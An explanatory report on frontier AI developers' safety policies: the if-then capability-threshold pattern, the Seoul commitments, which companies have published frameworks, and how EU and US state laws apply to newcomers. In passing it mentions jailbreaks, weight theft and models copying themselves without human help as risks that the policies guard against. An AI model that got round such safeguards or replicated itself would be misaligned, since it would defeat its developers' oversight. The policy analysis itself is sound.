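# Safety policies of frontier AI developers and how late adopters come into compliance

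## What a frontier safety policy is and how the practice began

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, sets out how it will test them for severe risks, what protections it will put in place, and when it will stop. Companies publish these documents under different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

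The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic (2023) used similar figures in the first version of its policy, but counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Such policies mostly leave out bias, misinformation and privacy, though Cohere and Nvidia include some everyday harms in theirs.

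### The if-then pattern

Under most of the policies, if a model shows ability X in test Y, then safeguard Z must be in place before the developer trains the model further, uses it internally or releases it. Anthropic's chief executive used the phrase "if-then structure" to explain his company's policy at the AI Safety Summit in Britain (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He wanted this structure because developers can be fairly sure that next year's model will be better overall, but much less sure whether it will be better at specific tasks, such as building biological weapons.

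*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example of a dangerous ability: interactively advising a malicious person through the production and release of a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as this one, at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are numerical. Anthropic's first policy set the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

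Test Y is the hard part. Ideally the developer would give determined amateurs some basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group made a working weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run. A developer can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory difficulties, but this is still slow and expensive, so most testing in 2024 used something much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry that are strictly easier than the real task. These questions are informative mainly when the model does badly, because a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser. If the model answers them all, it may or may not be one, and the developer has to pay for a better test or act as though the threshold were near. Some policies therefore build in a buffer by requiring the safeguards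 while the model is still approaching the threshold.

A poor score also means little if the testers didn't try very hard. The same model might do far better with different prompts, a little extra training, or access to software tools. Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out the most a model can do, so that they don't underestimate it. Anthropic's 2023 policy wrote this into the threshold itself: a model counted as dangerous if it had the ability already, or if further training techniques costing less than 1% of the original training could give it the ability. (There is an opposite error too. A model may score well because it memorised the answers from its training data.)

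Safeguard Z, in the Carnegie Endowment example, has two parts, because the malicious person could get the advice in two ways. He can use a jailbreak, which means phrasing requests to get around the model's training to refuse. Or he can steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and remove the refusals himself. So the developer must release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

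The activities a developer must stop depend on which protection is missing. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that shaped the practice, a developer that can't prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that can't protect the model's weights must secure them as well as it can and must not build more models with similar abilities until its security is adequate.

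Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are hard to accommodate in this scheme. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights of a model past the weapons threshold would therefore defeat both halves of the safeguard. The developer would have to find out whether the model is past the threshold before release, since finding out afterwards would do little to help.

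Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so developers have used it to decide when to test them. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind planned to re-evaluate its models whenever training compute had grown six-fold, or after three months of fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model), according to *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024). Legislators have since used training compute to help decide which developers a law covers.

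Some published policies follow only part of the pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies then in existence. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to full elicitation. All twelve described some safeguards on deployment, so three described safeguards without setting capability thresholds.

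### Usage policies and system cards

Developers also publish usage policies, which a newcomer could easily mistake for frontier safety policies. A usage policy sets rules for customers. It might forbid them to seek help with a weapon, and the company can cut off those who try. A frontier safety policy applies to the company itself and determines whether it may offer a model at all, given what the model can do and how good the defences are. OpenAI (2025) described separate teams for the two kinds of work as of February 2025. A preparedness team identified and measured dangerous capabilities, while platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, watched for violations and acted on them.

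A system card, or model card, describes one model: its abilities and limits, the tests the developer ran, and its intended uses. The card may show what proportion of virology questions the model answered correctly, but the reader needs the safety policy to know what proportion should have triggered stronger protections. Anthropic's first policy explicitly connected the two by listing model cards, along with an acceptable use policy, among the measures the company had to maintain for its existing models.

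### From METR's proposal to three company policies

The idea came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, contributed much of the thinking. METR said a good policy should state which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, which protections the developer needs, how the developer will catch early warnings, whether the developer is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its commitments.

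Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the general idea. In it, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be of real use to an attacker. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level.

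The analogy with biosafety has a weakness, which Anthropic acknowledged. The highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define its tests before training any level 3 model. This was a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that part of the policy was only a promise to write the rest later. Even this incomplete policy took substantial work. Amodei said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on it for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs.

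OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could further develop only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind (2024) published its framework on 17 May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. That version did not specify which safeguards each level required. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that the company would decide this case by case and said it intended to work out the mapping in a later version.

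METR's case for these policies was partly that people who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry premature can agree on the same conditional commitment, because it requires little beyond testing if the dangerous abilities never arrive. The commitment also helps a company plan ahead, since it has to start hiring security engineers now if level 3 security must exist before the level 3 model does. Governments could observe how the policies work and adopt what succeeds.

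METR acknowledged the difficulties. The tests might miss a danger, or raise so many false alarms that people ignored them. Worse, cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones carried on. METR's remedy was an escape clause that let a developer keep scaling if it believed the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other options, such as pressing for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This is honest, but it loosens the commitment when competition is fiercest, so later policies are worth checking for a similar clause.

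METR also expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient", and it revised the page in October 2023 after readers worried that it was presenting these policies as a good substitute for regulation. A few days later, Amodei told the summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation. The British government had included "responsible capability scaling" in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of practices for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge.

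### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish policies of this kind. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies by then, according to the original edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so the other thirteen companies were agreeing to write new ones.

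The text of the promise is in UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Under the eight numbered paragraphs, the companies would:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
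- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one, up to not developing or deploying it at all;
- keep investing in their ability to do all this, and assign people and resources to it;
- report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders played in checking them.

The commitments left companies a good deal of discretion. Companies chose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold disproportionately sensitive commercial information. The definition of frontier AI covered only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose models had fallen behind could therefore argue that the commitments on testing and thresholds no longer applied to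 anything it was building, though the promise to publish a framework by the French summit has no explicit exception of this kind.

That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, giving the companies a little under nine months. MLex (2025) reported that three days before the opening, the British government added four companies to the list of signatories: Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then, Zhipu.ai had been the only Chinese signatory.

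The commitments were voluntary. The text contains no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or publishes something with little substance, and it sets up no body to judge compliance. There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would be enough. Four major developers had agreed at the British summit in 2023 to open their systems for testing before release, but three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In the press release announcing the commitments, UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe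 and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Regulation followed in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act placed legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice sets out a Safety and Security Framework that signatories can use to meet them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force from 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (quoted by METR).

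## Which developers have published a policy and which have not

At least twelve developers have published a frontier safety policy, and all twelve signed the Seoul commitments. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had twelve entries in December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, gives the same total in 2026.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories have published a policy, and so have two of the four that joined in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia. Most published around the deadline, and most companies that missed it did not publish later in the year. METR first posted its list of policies on 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit at which they were due. By March the list had eleven entries, though xAI's was a draft. Nvidia's was the only one added by December. The six original signatories with no entry in March (IBM, Inflection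 AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) still had none in December.

### The register

The table has one row per document because Anthropic and OpenAI now have two each. "By March 2025" means the document was already on METR's list that month. "Listed December 2025" means METR's December 2025 list is the latest record of the document.

| Developer | Document | First published | Latest version on record | Voluntary or legal |
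|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | v3.4, between May and November 2026 | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | December 2025 | Legal: California's SB 53 and other rules |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | May 2026 | Legal: SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
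| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | v3.1, 17 April 2026 | Voluntary in origin; no separate legal document |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (at first Frontier AI Framework) | By March 2025 | Version 2, between December 2025 and June 2026 | Voluntary in origin |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (at first Risk Management Framework) | Draft by March 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Voluntary at first, legal since December 2025 |
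| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
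| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Between March and December 2025 | Listed December 2025 | Voluntary |

Most of the recently published policies come from five American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit and a panel of experts grade nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

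Some of these documents change quickly. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four earlier versions over 29 months. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 19 November METR had recorded four more versions, so anyone who quotes the policy needs to give the version number. Companies do not always announce changes. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework without a press release, the first time it had done so, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member.

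Recording only whether a developer has a policy misses changes between versions, and a new version can be stricter in one place and looser in another. Meta's first policy set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lowers the bar to whether the model would "substantially contribute", which should cover more models. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. But in the first version, as METR quoted it, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. In the corresponding sentence of the second version, Meta promises only to apply the measures in a table.

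### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. The company said it would use the framework to comply with that law and other regulation. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

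OpenAI made a similar division five months later. When it announced its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that no law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to the company's legal duties.

The split exists partly because the laws and the companies define the problem differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as severe any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the second version of the Preparedness Framework does not track. It applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training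 compute, whereas OpenAI can apply the Preparedness Framework to any model it considers dangerous enough.

The two documents still have much in common. The top two tiers for chemical and biological weapons in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeat, nearly word for word, the "high" and "critical" thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

Legal exposure is probably another reason, although Anthropic did not mention it in its announcement. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. California can therefore try to enforce any promise that a company puts in its legal document. If the company puts the same promise in a separate voluntary policy instead, it can withdraw it later and face only some criticism.

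Companies have done this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. In its December statement, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection reaches only the commitments in the compliance framework. Two months afterwards Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, and the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse that version's retreat on pausing. (The change was hardly quiet, since Anthropic published the new version with a changelog. But SB 53 would not have stood in its way.)

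The GovAI commentator thinks the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes that Google DeepMind does not seem to have copied it. If a company's policy is also its framework under California law, the public benefits because any improvement to the policy automatically becomes a legal commitment. But the company may then hesitate to write down anything it isn't sure it can deliver. A separate voluntary document leaves room for more ambitious material. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, which a company could hardly promise to carry out by itself.

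xAI took a third course and turned its voluntary policy into its legal one. The Risk Management Framework contained a sentence about "two major categories of AI risk", malicious use and loss of control. In December 2025 xAI (2025) published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework with almost the same sentence, adding that the document complies with California's act. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has moved towards Europe. It covers four categories of risk, the same four as OpenAI's legal document, and it takes terminology from the EU Code of Practice.

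### How to tell which document binds

Readers cannot tell from a policy's title whether it is voluntary or legally required. Microsoft's voluntary policy and OpenAI's legally required one are both called the Frontier Governance Framework. Meta called its first policy the Frontier AI Framework in early 2025, before California adopted "frontier AI framework" as a legal term.

A reader can check whether a developer regards a document as its legal framework by looking for a sentence that ties it to a particular law, usually in the introduction. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that under the California act "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". The document also lists OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible for the EU. Anthropic, by contrast, introduces version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary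 framework. If a developer has only one document and it has no such sentence, an outsider can't be certain whether the developer regards it as the legal one, so it is worth asking.

The public can read all of OpenAI's California framework but only a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, the document that the EU Code calls for. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the publicly available version of that summary.

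A developer's duty to comply with its own framework has little force where the framework contains only options. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could consult nobody and still comply with that sentence. Similarly, xAI "may utilize" benchmarks to measure whether its models would help with weapons of mass destruction. Both developers also make firmer commitments that an outsider could check. OpenAI will reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and xAI will fully assess the risks from its frontier models at least once a year.

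A developer's promise may go unchecked even if it is firm and appears in the right document. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the suspicions of California's attorney general.

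### Developers without a policy

Eight of the twenty signatories have no frontier safety policy on METR's list. The table adds two Chinese developers that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and three newer American companies.

| Developer | Seoul signatory | Position | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Yes | No policy on METR's list; the Future of Life Institute has since urged it to publish a full one | December 2025; June 2026 |
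| IBM | Yes | Has summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Yes | Has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices | December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | Yes | No policy | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No policy | December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Yes | No policy | June 2026 |
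| MiniMax | Yes, from February 2025 | No policy | December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Yes, from February 2025 | No policy | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | No policy | June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No policy | June 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Reflection AI | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |

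Mistral is the notable European developer without a published policy. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine companies in its index. DeepSeek also got an F for frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus despite having published no policy. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulation they operate under, so a frameworks grade above F does not mean that a company has a policy.

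IBM and Samsung have each published a document about AI, but METR mentions these separately and does not count either as a policy for managing severe risks from frontier models. IBM's summary describes how the company governs AI in general, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on a phone or other device.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI never made the Seoul promise, so they have not broken it. The first two did not exist when the sixteen companies signed in May 2024. All three may also be exempt from California's duty to publish, because most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed thresholds for both training compute and revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very large model without having to publish a frontier AI framework.

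The compute test also has gaps. In October 2025 outside analysts estimated that only a few models were above its threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek's latest models were not, although tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer may therefore lack a policy because no rule requires one, and outsiders can't infer from this how safe its models are.

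### Why trackers disagree

Trackers give different totals, mainly because they use different criteria. Counting any safety document from a Seoul signatory would include IBM and Samsung, for a total of fourteen companies out of twenty. METR excludes those two and counts twelve.

Requiring a policy to cover certain risks can lower the number further. In METR's comparison, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons or loss of control. A tracker that counted only policies on catastrophic risks might well exclude Cohere. It would be more likely to include Nvidia, whose framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as large-scale discrimination.

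Or a tracker could require capability thresholds, which would remove Naver, Cohere and Nvidia and leave nine.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, made the strictest count by checking each company against everything it had promised. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, it found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one component. The following month, METR's list of published policies included both Meta and xAI. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded that a document existed, while the Midas Project compared it with the full text of the promise.

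Trackers have disagreed about whether Zhipu AI, or Z.ai, has published a framework. A table that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025 listed Z.ai as a signatory with a published framework that it was still implementing. A month later METR listed the company among those that had published nothing, and the institute's July 2026 index also reported that Z.ai had no published framework. The November table drew partly on companies' survey answers, so the institute may have been relying on Z.ai's own description of its work. METR's listing seems the safer one to rely on, since the institute later reported the same thing.

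The count also depends on which companies are reviewed. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, five of which have a policy. It includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which a tracker of the Seoul commitments would omit, but leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller signatories that have published policies. Counting documents instead of companies now gives a total of fourteen, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have two.

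Twelve out of twenty is the most reasonable figure for how many signatories kept their promise to publish. The promise concerned severe risks, which rules out IBM's summary and Samsung's device policy, though Cohere's place on the list is debatable. Nine is the better figure for how many of the companies have said what level of dangerous ability would make them act.

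## Working out which rules apply to a developer and from what date

A developer that has no policy may be breaking the law, or no law may apply to it yet. This depends on how much computation went into its largest model, how much revenue it had last year, where people can use the model, and when it released the model. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | In force | Time allowed for newcomers |
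|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | No test | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | Two weeks to notify the Commission, then up to four weeks to finish a framework under the Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the full duties | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the full duties | 1 January 2027 | None |
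| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the full duties | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 90 days, for the audit only |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | No test for the safety duties | 22 January 2026 | At least a year without fines |

### Training compute

A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, using a standard approximation:

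training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token. Many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The factor is 6 because each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter.

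A hypothetical start-up, Tarn, trains its first model, Tarn-1, on 40 trillion tokens. The model has 60 billion active parameters, so training takes 6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^25, operations. This is over the European threshold and well under the American one. Its successor, Tarn-2, has 200 billion active parameters and trains on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is over both thresholds.

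In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on the safety duties described in the Code of Practice. A Mondaq guide to the Illinois law gives 10^25 as the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, but that figure marks only the systemic-risk tier. The guide also reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer outside the state laws this year may therefore soon be covered by them.

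The American duties can begin before a model is finished. The Californian law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, counting the computing power they intend to use. So a company that already has enough revenue seems to need a published framework on the day it starts its first training run above 10^26, which could be many months before release.

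### Revenue

A company that passes the compute test is a frontier developer in all three states. Its basic duties are to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, to report critical safety incidents, and to make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

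Revenue from any business counts, not only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with enough revenue would become a large frontier developer as soon as its research lab trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Moving the lab into a subsidiary would make no difference, because affiliates' revenue also counts. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

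A start-up with a big technology company among its investors is harder to classify. If the investor controls it, the investor's revenue counts too, so the start-up is large even if it has sold almost nothing. But the definition of an affiliate doesn't say how big a stake amounts to control, so the start-up should get legal advice before it begins training.

The revenue test uses the previous full calendar year, so a company's status under it can change only on 1 January. If its sales pass $500 million in March, it has nine months to prepare. It can also stop meeting the test after a year of lower sales.

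### Where the model is available

Which rules apply to a developer depends much more on where its customers are than on where it is headquartered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. On Mondaq's reading, all three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major developer in the world. The EU rules also apply to foreign companies that place their models on the European market.

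A developer could avoid the European rules by not offering its model in Europe. Blocking customers in New York would be a less reliable way to avoid that state's act, which also covers models that a company develops or operates there without selling them. A developer of open-weight models can't easily keep them out of either place, because it can't control where people run copies.

Under the state laws, giving outside testers access to a model doesn't count as deploying it if the main purpose is to evaluate it. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

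### Release dates and start dates

Under the EU rules, a model released on or after 2 August 2025 must comply from release, while the provider of an older model has until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The later deadline applies model by model, so a developer still selling a model from early 2025 has until then to bring it into line, but gets no extra time for its newer models. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

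California's law has applied in full since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Guides written before the amendment may describe coverage tests that never took effect. Large developers must register before 1 January 2027 through a portal that New York opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

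Illinois's law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement covering its identity, owners and contacts, and every frontier developer must comply with the law's whistleblower protections. The framework and audit requirements follow a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, sets no later start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, but Illinois won't require that framework until 2028. This should cause little trouble in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

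South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 operations. The duties have applied since January, but the responsible ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can extend this period, so a developer entering the Korean market should check whether it is still in effect.

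### How long newcomers have

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. A company that has planned a training run large enough to meet the threshold knows this before the run starts, so it can't sensibly wait for the run to finish before notifying the Commission.

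If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it must complete its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give a complete copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that hasn't signed can show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

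Illinois gives a company 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, or until 1 January 2028 if that is later, but only for the independent audit. The National Law Review (2026) summary of the signed act also applies the 90 days to the audit and mentions no such period for the framework.

California and New York give new large developers no grace period for their framework duties. A company that becomes a large developer on 1 January must have its framework written, in use and on its website that day. New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A company that expects to become a large developer in January should ask the state's new AI office the autumn before how to file early.

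These rules are hard on a company that notices late, though probably not unfair. Crossing the revenue threshold takes a year of sales and crossing the compute threshold takes a very expensive training run, so neither should surprise the company. Legislators could still have allowed 90 days for the framework, as Illinois did for the audit, without losing much.

### The example with dates

Suppose Tarn has signed the Code of Practice and sells access to its models in the EU and all three states. It settles the plan for Tarn-1 on 1 September 2026 and releases the model in January 2027. It starts training Tarn-2 in May 2027 and releases it that October. Its revenue is $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, and it has no affiliates.

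| Date | What happens | What Tarn must do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Two weeks have passed since Tarn settled its plan | Notify the Commission about Tarn-1 |
| 13 October 2026 | Four weeks have passed since Tarn notified the Commission | Complete its Safety and Security Framework, then send the AI Office a copy by 20 October |
| January 2027 | Tarn-1 goes on sale | Nothing under the state laws, since Tarn-1 is below 10^26 |
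| May 2027 | Training of Tarn-2 begins | Notify the Commission again; begin to follow the states' basic rules for frontier developers |
| October 2027 | Tarn-2 goes on sale | Publish the basic transparency report |
| 1 January 2028 | Tarn becomes a large frontier developer | Have a frontier AI framework in place for all three states, and disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois |
| 31 March 2028 | The 90 days in Illinois run out | Begin the yearly independent audits |

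The European rules require Tarn to have its first policy in 2026, more than a year before any US state requires one. A developer that reads only the American laws could easily miss this. State law would have required Tarn to publish a policy by 2028 anyway, and Tarn could base that policy on the European one.

Because Tarn earned $400 million in 2026, the full state duties don't apply to it at any point in 2027, even though it trains and releases a model above 10^26 operations that year. If it had earned $600 million, it would have needed a framework in California and New York in May 2027, when training began. Illinois would still not have required one until January 2028.

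Tarn will probably know about the change in advance. If its 2027 revenue arrives evenly through the year, it passes $500 million in mid-September, which leaves about three and a half months to finish the document. Delaying the release of Tarn-2 into 2028 wouldn't postpone the framework requirement, because Tarn became a frontier developer when it started training.

A company in this position should write down its reasoning. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) recommends a coverage memorandum recording how the company classified its model, its assumptions about compute, its affiliates' revenue, its connections to New York and any exceptions it relies on. The memorandum is most useful to a company that falls just below a threshold, because someone will eventually ask why it has no safety framework.

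Outsiders have less information. They can estimate training compute if the developer has disclosed the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, but many developers disclose neither, and private companies seldom publish their revenue. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company on a state's list counts as a large developer under that state's law, but a company missing from it may be too small to qualify or may have failed to file.

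### Cases the tests handle badly

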